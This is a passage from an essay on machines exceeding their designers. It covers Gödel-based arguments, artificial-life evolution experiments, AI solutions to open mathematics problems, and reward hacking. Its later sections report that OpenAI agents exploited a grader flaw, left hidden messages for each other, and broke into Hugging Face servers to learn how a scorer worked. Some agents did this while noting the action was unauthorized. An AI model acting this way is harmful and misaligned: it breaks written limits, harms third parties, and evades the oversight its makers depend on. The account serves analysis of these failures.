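Suppose the rule for listing the stages below ω also checks whether each number in turn has property P. As long as it finds no exception, it lists the ordinary stages. If it finds one, it lists stage ω + 1 as one of the stages below ω. Stage ω would then have its own consistency as an axiom, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. But stage ω + 1 has an axiom that stage ω is consistent, so it can prove that all numbers have property P.

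We learn nothing new about P from the proof. The rule describes a proper sequence of stages only if P has no exceptions, so we would have to know that P has none before we could trust the new axiom.

In 1962 the American logician Solomon Feferman obtained a more powerful result by using a stronger kind of new axiom, which states that if a system proves a formula for each number separately, the formula holds for all numbers. With these axioms, every truth of arithmetic is provable at some stage. But no machine can list all and only the rules that describe proper sequences of stages. If a machine chooses its stages by a fixed method and never goes wrong, the whole process is again a single formal system with a Gödel sentence.

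Turing used "ingenuity" for the mechanical part of this work and "intuition" for the judgement about which stages to trust. A defender of Lucas could say that only people have intuition. But she would need evidence that people can make such judgements correctly without limit, and Turing's theorem provides none.

The parent in Myhill's line cannot prove that its own offspring asserts only truths. If it could, it could also prove the Gödel sentence that it added to the offspring's axioms. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, studied what happens if parents do know that their offspring assert only truths. He considered idealised thinking machines that know all the consequences of what they know, and measured them by the ordinals they can name.

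Suppose machine X creates machine Y, knows Y's program, and knows that Y asserts only truths. X can then write a program that lists every ordinal Y could ever name. X knows the list is correct, so it can name an ordinal larger than any on the list and therefore scores higher than Y. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so a line of machines in which each creates the next in this way must also end.

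Alexander points out that Y may still be faster than X and better at practical problems. The result doesn't hold if two machines create Y together and neither knows the whole program. The result is compatible with Myhill's, because Myhill's machines know their offspring's program but don't know that it is truthful. In these idealised settings, a machine can build a successor that proves more than it does, or one whose truthfulness it can guarantee, but not one that meets both conditions.

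### Real mathematicians and real machines

Lucas and Penrose need an ideal mathematician because the argument fails for real ones. A person proves only finitely many theorems in her lifetime, and a machine can print any finite list. To find a difference that Gödel's theorem guarantees, one has to ask what she would prove if she had unlimited time and made no mistakes. Nobody can observe that, and the question may not have a definite answer.

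The advantage that people have over some machines is also available to other machines. Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so they accept its Gödel sentence, which a machine restricted to Peano arithmetic cannot prove. But a machine that uses the standard axioms of set theory can prove it. Machines can also follow Gödel's reasoning. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar used a program to check a complete proof of the first incompleteness theorem. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that set theory itself is consistent, but no proof from weaker assumptions, and a machine could use the same reasons.

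A consistent machine that proves theorems from a fixed set of rules cannot prove every truth of arithmetic, and neither can any line of descendants that such rules generate. People either share this limit or are not equivalent to any machine of this kind, and Gödel's theorem does not determine which. The theorem also gives no reason to doubt that a machine can prove theorems its designers could not, since the truths it cannot prove may be far beyond what people will ever prove.

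## Whether self-reproducing programs keep growing more complex

Von Neumann's question about evolution concerned improvement that nobody plans, unlike that of a line of machines designed to keep adding Gödel sentences. His construction guarantees that offspring can inherit a useful change to D, but not that useful changes keep appearing. Since the 1950s, researchers have tested whether they do by letting programs reproduce, mutate and compete inside computers.

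### Barricelli's numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian mathematician, ran the first known experiments in the spring of 1953 on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In a 1954 paper, published in English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026), he argued that reproduction and mutation are not enough to start a process like biological evolution.

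Barricelli's organisms were whole numbers in a row of squares. Under his first rules, each number copied itself into the row below, and collisions produced new numbers. The fittest numbers survived, but they remained plain numbers however often they mutated. He therefore changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only in the presence of different numbers, as he explained in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962).

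Suppose a 2 stands in square 0 and a 3 in square 2. In the next row, the 2 moves two places, to square 2. Because the 3 stood there one step earlier, a second 2 appears three places from where the first one started, in square 3. The 3 moves to square 5, where no other number stood, so it makes no extra copy. If two different numbers land in the same square, the square stays empty or a mutation rule puts a new number there.

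Under these rules, numbers formed groups that reproduced as units. If each of the n numbers in a group has only two versions, the group has 2^n possible versions, so it can vary far more than its members. Some groups were parasites that could reproduce only next to a host and destroyed it in the process.

Barricelli ran worlds of 512 squares for more than 5,000 generations. At first, a single simple group took over each world within a few hundred generations. Its numbers no longer collided in ways that caused mutations, so evolution stopped. He restarted it by using different mutation rules in different parts of a world and by exchanging stretches of 50 to 100 numbers between worlds. In the best-documented run, the dominant group grew until, soon after generation 1,800, its pattern repeated every 72 numbers. It then evolved more slowly and kept the 72-number pattern length until the end.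 When Barricelli put a group from generation 5,000 next to one from generation 1,800, the later group wiped out the earlier one in fewer than 30 generations.

Barricelli admitted that he did not fully understand why his method worked, and later attempts with other combinations of rules usually failed. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, repeated his experiments and extended them to two dimensions. In their summary, he found that a world with one rule throughout produces organisms but not open-ended evolution, while a patchwork of rules keeps the world active for longer.

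### Tierra and its parasites

Barricelli's organisms had little to do except spread. Thomas Ray, an American ecologist, used computer programs instead, which can in principle do anything a computer can. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. He wrote one program of 80 instructions, which reproduces in five steps:

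1. It finds its own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
3. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
4. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
5. It releases the copy, which receives its own simulated processor.

About 375 such programs, together with the copies they are building, fill 80 per cent of the memory. Tierra then begins to delete programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that make the most errors. It also flips a random binary digit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

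Ray traced the first parasite to a single flipped digit. The program marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. A mutation in instruction 42 changes the 1100 to 1110. The program then treats the start of its copying routine as its own end, calculates its length as 45, and produces offspring with no copying routine. But Tierra lets a program run its neighbours' instructions, though not overwrite them. The short offspring finds a copying routine in a nearby 80-instruction program and uses it to copy itself.

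Other programs then evolved in ways Ray had not planned. Some with 79 instructions resisted the parasite, and a parasite with 51 got around their resistance. When a parasite ran the code of a "hyper-parasite", the hyper-parasite took over its processor and used it to copy itself. After hyper-parasites had driven the parasites to extinction, programs of 61 instructions appeared that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Cheats of 27 instructions then evolved to exploit them.

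Most of these newcomers were shorter than the ancestor. If every program gets the same amount of processor time, one that takes half as many steps to copy itself reproduces twice as often. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the shortest self-copying program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. The parasite saves instructions by using a neighbour's. It can reproduce successfully even though it can do less on its own, so selection can favour less complicated programs.

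Ray could change this pressure by changing how Tierra shares out processor time:

| Processor time per turn | What happened to length |
|---|---|
| The same for every program | Small programs and parasites spread |
| Proportional to length | Lengths stayed in the 80s for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 |
| More than proportional to length | Lengths usually rose to the upper hundreds and levelled off, but in one run they passed 23,000 |

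Longer programs need not be more complex. Standish measured a program's complexity by estimating how many of its instructions affect its behaviour, which he judged from its encounters with other programs. In a run of 6 billion instructions, the 80-instruction ancestor scored about 70, while a 397-instruction program that appeared more than halfway through scored only about 34. Standish warned that the score depends on how one defines behaviour, and that useful complexity might take longer to build up in the idle parts of long programs.

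### A harder function in Avida

In Avida, a later system with a similar design, experimenters can reward programs with extra processor time for carrying out calculations besides reproducing. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used these rewards in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to find out how programs could acquire a function that requires many instructions working together.

The function, EQU, compares two strings of binary digits and returns a 1 wherever they agree. The programs' only built-in logical instruction was NAND, which returns a 0 where both digits are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NANDs. Here are the steps for the inputs 1100 and 1010:

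| Step | Digits combined by NAND | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1100 and 1010 | 0111 |
| 2 | 1100 and 0111 | 1011 |
| 3 | 1010 and 0111 | 1101 |
| 4 | 1011 and 1101 | 0110 (a 1 wherever the inputs differ) |
| 5 | 0110 and 0110 | 1001 (EQU) |

A program also has to fetch the inputs, keep the intermediate results and output the answer. The original program could only reproduce. The experimenters rewarded programs with extra processor time for performing any of nine functions, and gave larger rewards for harder ones. Performing NOT, one of the simplest, doubled a program's processor time, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

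EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, each of up to 3,600 programs. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them. Programs built EQU out of simpler functions, which selection could preserve only if they were useful in themselves, but no particular simpler function was essential. The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but EQU also depended on many earlier ones. Some of the mutations along the way were harmful when they appeared.

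This is the clearest evidence that heritable mutation and selection can make programs more complicated in von Neumann's sense, since the descendants can do something their ancestor could not. The experimenters did not write the programs that perform EQU, but they chose to reward EQU and the simpler functions. A program that performs all nine functions gains no further reward for performing others.

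### Loops that change by colliding

In the late 1990s, Hiroki Sayama, a Japanese researcher on complex systems, built a cellular automaton in which collisions lead to natural selection, as von Neumann had suggested they might. He modified Langton's self-reproducing loop and used nine states per cell. Langton's loops stay where they are when they have no room left to reproduce, but Sayama's can dissolve when something goes wrong, which makes room for others.

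When a growing loop hits another, the collision can alter the signals that determine its shape. This sometimes produces a loop of a different size, and its offspring inherit that size. The rule is deterministic, so these variants arise without random mutation, and the limit on description length that applies to von Neumann's grid applies here too.

A population of larger loops usually evolves towards the smallest loops that can reproduce, because a small loop finishes its offspring sooner and needs less free space around it. Chris Salzberg and Sayama later found that loops of the same size could carry many different arrangements of signals, so counting sizes misses some of the variety. But the loops have no task besides reproduction that would make a larger body useful.

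### Von Neumann's design in a world of self-copiers

Programs in Tierra and Avida normally copy themselves directly, whereas von Neumann's machine copies a description of itself and decodes it to build its offspring. McMullin and colleagues showed that a program using von Neumann's method could reproduce in Tierra and that its decoding table could change. They also pointed out that his reasons for using a separate description don't apply in Tierra. A program there can read any part of the memory without disturbing it, so even a large, active program can copy itself by reading its own code.

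McMullin and Hasegawa (2011), in *Von Neumann Redux*, put a self-reproducing program into Avida. Its description consisted of symbols, each of which a table in the working program turned into an instruction. The description also included the table. They expected selection to keep the table stable in the short term but allow some changes over longer periods.

In every run McMullin and Hasegawa reported, simple self-copiers fairly quickly replaced the original program. Self-copiers have no separate description or decoding table, so they don't have to decode anything, and in Avida lacking these parts put them at no disadvantage. McMullin and Hasegawa had expected self-copiers to take over if they appeared, because an Avida program can copy itself with as few as 15 instructions, but they were surprised that a single mutation could turn the original program into one. Once self-copiers had spread,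 the change was practically irreversible.

These were preliminary experiments with one program in one kind of world. They don't refute von Neumann's claim that machines above a certain threshold can build more complicated ones, because that claim is about what such machines can do. But they show that evolution may replace his method when an easier one is available. Living cells have no such alternative, since no known enzyme can copy a folded protein by inspecting it.

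Programs that copy themselves without a separate description can also grow more complex. They pass on their mutations, and the programs that evolved EQU were self-copiers of this kind.

### Two ways to measure open-endedness

Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) write in *Digital Genesis* that many of these systems produce a burst of novelty and then settle into a quasi-stable state without further qualitative changes. They add that nobody can argue convincingly that a digital world is open-ended without satisfactory criteria for open-endedness, which had not yet been found.

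Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed activity statistics in the early 1990s. The researcher first chooses what to count as a component of the system, such as a gene or a type of program. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component is present. A high count suggests that the component is useful, but the component may have survived by luck. The researcher therefore runs a second simulation in which births and deaths are random, and ignores counts from the first that are no higher than chance produces in the second. Evolution qualifies as unbounded if new components keep passing this threshold while the number of components, or their average count, keeps growing.

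In 1998 Bedau, Emile Snyder and Packard reported that the fossil record passes this test, while Echo, a well-known model of evolving agents, has only bounded activity. Alastair Channon, a British researcher on artificial life, reported in 2001 that his own simulation, Geb, passes it too. Geb's organisms have small neural networks for brains and compete by fighting and reproducing. Few people would say Geb rivals life on Earth, so the test seems too easy to capture all that people mean by open-endedness.

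Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). An observer watches the system's products appear one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let E(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

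- **Novelty.** For every t and every later T, there is a still later product T′ with E(t, T′) > E(t, T). Products further in the future eventually become harder to predict.
- **Learnability.** If t < t′ < T, then E(t′, T) < E(t, T). Seeing more products makes any given later one easier to predict.

A source of random digits fails the second condition, because its past doesn't help anyone predict its future.

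These measures can give conflicting results even for a simple system. Suppose a simulated world selects programs only for length, and in every generation the winning program has one more idle instruction than its parent. If each added instruction is a component, the average count is about 50 after 100 generations and about 500 after 1,000. In a comparison run with random births and deaths, programs lose instructions as often as they gain them, so few counts rise as high. Activity therefore seems unbounded. But an observer who has seen programs of 80, 81 and 82 instructions can predict the rest, so the system is not novel by Hughes and colleagues' definition. Standish's measure stays flat because the added instructions do nothing.

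Under the second definition, whether something is novel depends on the observer. Someone with unlimited computing time could predict every future state of a deterministic grid, so they would find nothing novel in it, although it might keep surprising everyone else forever.

### Programs from random code

The experiments with Tierra and Avida began with a self-reproducing program that a person had written. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether one could arise from random code.

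In their main experiment, they filled 131,072 tapes with 64 random bytes each. They then repeatedly joined two tapes, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated the tapes again. The programming language has only ten instructions, so most random bytes are not instructions. They did not reward any kind of program. Little happened for a long time, but in about 40 per cent of runs, self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds and quickly took over.

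Agüera y Arcas and colleagues got similar results without random mutations, so the tapes' changes to each other were enough to produce them. Ashford and colleagues note that the result resembles Barricelli's, because in both systems self-reproducing structures arise from simple interactions without anyone designing them.

This is strong evidence that self-reproduction in general doesn't need the millions of parts von Neumann guessed, since one tape has only 64 bytes. It is weaker evidence against his threshold for building other machines, because his constructor assembles a machine from simple parts, whereas these programs use ready-made instructions that copy whole bytes. Self-copying programs also didn't appear spontaneously in every language. None did in a language with a single, more primitive instruction, although the researchers could write one by hand. The experiment shows how self-reproduction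 can begin, but it doesn't show that complexity keeps rising afterwards.

### Searches guided by AI models

Researchers usually have to watch simulations to decide whether anything interesting is happening. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues automated part of this work. They used a neural network trained on images and text to compare pictures from successive stages of a simulation, and looked for simulations whose pictures kept differing, by the network's measure, from earlier ones in the same run.

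They applied this test to all 262,144 rules of the same general type as the Game of Life, which ranked in the top 5 per cent. The search can find promising worlds far faster than a person. But it uses one network to measure how new the patterns look over a limited time, and a pattern can keep changing its appearance without gaining any abilities.

In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar and others used a language model to write and modify programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a shared memory. In each round, the model had to write a program that beat all the earlier winners. Over many rounds, the programs became better at fighting human-written opponents that the search had not used, and programs from separate runs came to behave more alike. The language model had learned from code written by people, so the programs' complexity did not all come from mutation and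 selection within the game.

### Why growth stops

The most common explanation is that the worlds are too simple. Standish reports the view that programs in Tierra and Avida quickly adapt to an undemanding environment and exhaust its possibilities. Barricelli's patchwork worlds and the evolution of EQU support this explanation, since evolution went further when the surroundings offered more. But richer surroundings may not be enough. Ray's team tried to produce a "Cambrian explosion" by running Tierra programs on computers connected through the Internet. According to Standish, the programs kept a kind of multicellular organisation that the team had given them, but did not become more complex. Taylor and colleagues think that digital worlds need more realistic energy and matter, and a more carefully designed relationship between organisms and their environment.

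A fixed code may also partly explain why programs stop growing more complex, if McMullin and colleagues are right that a code that can evolve opens other routes. There is little evidence for this so far, because the code changed only slightly in Tierra, and self-copiers soon replaced the program with an evolvable code in Avida. Programs can gain complicated functions without such a code, as they did when they evolved EQU.

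Copying errors also limit how long programs can get. If one instruction in 1,000 goes wrong, Tierra copies an 80-instruction program without error about 92 per cent of the time, but a 1,400-instruction program only about 25 per cent of the time. Ray did not lower the mutation rate as programs grew, and two of his populations died out soon after their dominant programs had grown from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Longer programs therefore need more accurate copying or greater tolerance of errors.

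The experiments may also have been too short or too small. In Tierra, program lengths sometimes stayed in the 80s for more than a billion instructions, then grew severalfold within one or two million. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that a system has reached its limit.

Channon tested the effect of size in 2019 by enlarging Geb's world and its organisms' brains. When he enlarged only one of them, the complexity of the most complex organisms levelled off. When he enlarged both, it kept rising in runs of billions of reproductions, but only with the logarithm of the maximum population or brain size, whichever was smaller. If complexity is proportional to that logarithm, raising the limit from 1,000 to a million only doubles the complexity it allows. Earth's roughly 10^30 microbes would then allow only ten times as much complexity as 1,000 organisms. If life on Earth has gained far more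 than that, population size can't be the whole explanation.

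## What present AI systems do that their makers did not plan

The programs in Tierra and Avida evolved in small worlds that gave them little to do. Engineers now train much larger programs on tasks that matter to people. These larger programs provide evidence on two of the three senses in which a machine can exceed its designer: performing a task better than the designer, and doing something the designer did not foresee or want.

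In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. None of its designers could play at that level. They had trained it on human games and on games it played against itself.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test than Go, because nobody, including the designers, has solved them. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and about 650 remain unsolved. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 for a test by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. He picked problems that seemed especially difficult and interesting, and required that a solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

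Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. An attempt succeeded only if the model wrote a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. Two earlier OpenAI models and two Anthropic models solved none.

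Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets, which don't count towards its score. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
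| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra's disproof means that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n.

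Epoch AI supplied the statement of each problem, an offline library of papers, some mathematical software, a budget and a program that checks proofs. OpenAI supplied the training objective and the training data. Neither supplied the proofs, and in August 2026 nobody knew a proof for any of these problems. As with Ashby's chess machine, the makers only needed to recognise success.

The scores may understate how often a model finds a proof, because writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Epoch AI, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

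Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 open problems as solved by 29 October, with or without the help of AI. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They fall into 372 families, each with a main result and related ones. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent.

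OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so about 9 per cent of them led to a published result. This figure may understate the model's success rate, because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI has not published a list of the failures. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked it to, since without the list nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model can't solve.

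About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean. The rest depend on human readers, who soon found mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the same figure for Lean proofs. Sutherland, quoted in that article, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable and some proofs to contain possibly serious errors.

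News reports disagree about whether experts have approved the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed them. International Business Times says the group advised on how to publish the results but did not endorse them. The second account is more plausible, since nobody could have refereed hundreds of research papers in the time available.

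Even a proof in Lean establishes only that the formal statement is true. If the translation of the problem leaves out a condition, a flawless proof may settle a different question. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Epoch AI reduces this risk by finalizing the statement before the model starts work and rejecting a proof of anything else.

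In September 2026 OpenAI published its most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code, written so that a computer can check the proof, does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

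OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. OpenAI published the proof in Lean, and two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining it. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they do not want anyone to treat their participation as certification. Another result concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. OpenAI has shown its 1,147-page proof only to a small committee, so other mathematicians cannot judge it.

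It's also unclear how much people contributed. OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent (a language model that works in steps, using tools and reacting to the results). Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can repeat it. But several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model's makers specified neither the proofs nor, in some cases, the problems.

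Some experts find the mathematics less original than it first appears. Scientific American reports that the main step in one of Astra's earlier results combined ideas from two papers from 2016 and 2019, and it attributes such successes to patience in fitting known pieces together. Many human proofs also combine known ideas, and the objection concerns creativity rather than performance. A program that solves a problem nobody had solved has done better on that problem than its designers.

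The five Erdős solutions are better evidence of this than the 722 manuscripts, because an outside organisation chose the problems, set the conditions, checked every proof by computer and reported the failures. The advantage is uneven, however, since Astra solved none of the other 63 problems, even though Epoch AI tried most of them two to five times.

### Getting the score without doing the task

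In all these cases the makers got what they wanted. They can fail to because of how they give a learning system its goal. Reinforcement learning automates the rewards that Turing proposed for his child machine. A program called a grader scores each attempt, and high scores serve as rewards. The designer's wishes affect the result only as far as the grader measures them.

Suppose a designer wants a system that writes working programs, and her grader runs each program on 20 test cases. The system can score just as well by writing a program that only contains the 20 expected answers, which researchers call reward hacking. If the system writes a working program once in 1,000 attempts and a list of answers once in 100, training will reinforce the list ten times as often.

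Computer programs were doing things their makers had not planned long before present AI systems. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues, collects examples from simulated evolution. In the 1990s Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for their average speed, hoping they would evolve to walk. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that picked up speed by falling over. In another experiment, an evolutionary program had to repair faulty software for sorting lists, and the test was whether the output was in order. The repaired software passed by always returning an empty list, which has nothing out of order.

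In a third example, from Avida, Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested every mutant separately and deleted those that reproduced faster than their parents. Reproduction sped up anyway. He had used the same inputs in every test, and some programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then reproduced quickly in the main population. Mutation and selection are enough to explain this apparent deception, since any program that happened to behave this way survived the test.

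OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one of the company's own agents, which had to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown flaw in the system that tested its work, used it to reach the original package, and copied that into its answer. It received a high reward. In its recorded reasoning, the agent had asked whether this was allowed before going ahead.

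OpenAI later searched the records of a training run for similar behaviour, such as looking for hidden files or the grader's code. It found that such attempts became more frequent during the run and that training had reinforced them. The run contributed to a model that was involved in a much more serious incident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer security tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof of success. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag in any other way. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

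Instead, hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and passwords. OpenAI says no human directed them to do this.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others were copies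 of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The trouble began with tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, because they had read about such a check in ExploitGym's published description. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online, but also describes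 their long efforts to get past the scorer.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had, so the agents' attack went against their makers' intentions without improving their scores.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But refusal was rare. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in.

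Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help other agents. This doesn't fit the idea that each agent was trying to get the highest score for itself. Many of these agents had already concluded that they would fail, so they had little to lose. OpenAI also thinks the agents learned to cooperate in training, where it had let them work in teams.

These explanations are less certain than the numbers. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the main model and did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

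### A fault in the work or in the method

Samuel's view that machines have no will of their own implies that the incident came from human mistakes. There is plenty of evidence of such mistakes. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and had not taught them to stop and say so. It also ran the test without the instructions and safeguards it uses outside the laboratory. When it added the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into other systems on ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100.

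OpenAI's supervision also failed. The company has software that reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour, but it was not running the software on these tests. OpenAI says the software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July did not understand what the messages meant.

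Wiener would have recognised these events as what learning machines do when people state a goal imperfectly. But these agents broke written instructions that they had understood, whereas the sorcerer's broom, one of his examples, does exactly what its master told it to do. The goal was probably stated imperfectly in training, where cheating had sometimes earned a high score, and the instructions for the test could not undo that.

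His warning about speed also applies here. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the system in which agents had been leaving messages, which erased all the messages. By 8 July agents had found another way to communicate in the rebuilt system. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and OpenAI began to stop the tests only after that alert.

Samuel and Wiener could agree about all of this, but they would disagree about whether better work by the makers can prevent it. OpenAI is changing its graders to reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. If models trained this way also stop on kinds of impossible task they never saw in training, Samuel's reading will look better. If they behave well only in situations the new graders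 cover, and cheat in new ways elsewhere, that will support Wiener. The hundredfold improvement doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI measured it on the same kind of test and it shows only that the right surroundings can restrain a model.

It would also help to know how often agents cheat on tasks they could solve honestly. The 93 per cent figure suggests that impossible tasks were the main cause, but agents making progress had less reason to look for help, so their cheating might not show up in the messages. If agents cheat whenever it is easier than doing the work, removing the broken tasks will not be enough to stop the cheating.

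Finally, somebody would have to show that supervisors can recognise a new kind of misbehaviour in time. OpenAI found the rise in cheating during training only afterwards, with monitoring software it had improved by studying the incident. A fairer test would use software finalised in advance and check whether it catches behaviour nobody had described to it. Von Neumann's argument about errors foreseen only in general terms suggests that the software could catch such behaviour.

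## AI systems that copy themselves or help to build their successors

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things nobody had planned, but they did not build better agents. Von Neumann's own claim was about building, since he argued that a machine can produce another more complicated than itself. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, made a similar claim about intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. His argument goes:

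1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine is better at designing machines than the people who built it.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine can do the same, and so can the next, which leads to an "intelligence explosion".

Step 4 is plausible if the first machine was about the best that people could design, since a better designer should be able to improve on it. Step 5 needs an extra assumption about the size of the improvements. Suppose the second machine is one unit better than the first, the third is half a unit better than the second, the fourth is a quarter of a unit better than the third, and so on. Every machine then designs a better one, but none is two units better than the first.

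Good's machine has to be a better designer than its makers before it can start an intelligence explosion. Von Neumann's constructor doesn't have to understand what it builds, and it may be worse than people at every intellectual task. It needs only to copy descriptions, build from them, and pass on any changes. Those changes have no direction without selection, whereas Good's machine designs its successors to be better. Good's argument also leaves out construction, although a better design has no effect until somebody builds the machine.

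### Copying a model

An AI model is mostly a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection that carries 10 billion bits per second.

In von Neumann's scheme, B does the copying. He regarded copying as the decisive step, but on a modern computer it takes one command. The hard part is A's job, building the machine. Von Neumann's automaton builds its offspring out of loose parts, while a copied AI model can't run without a second computer that somebody has already built.

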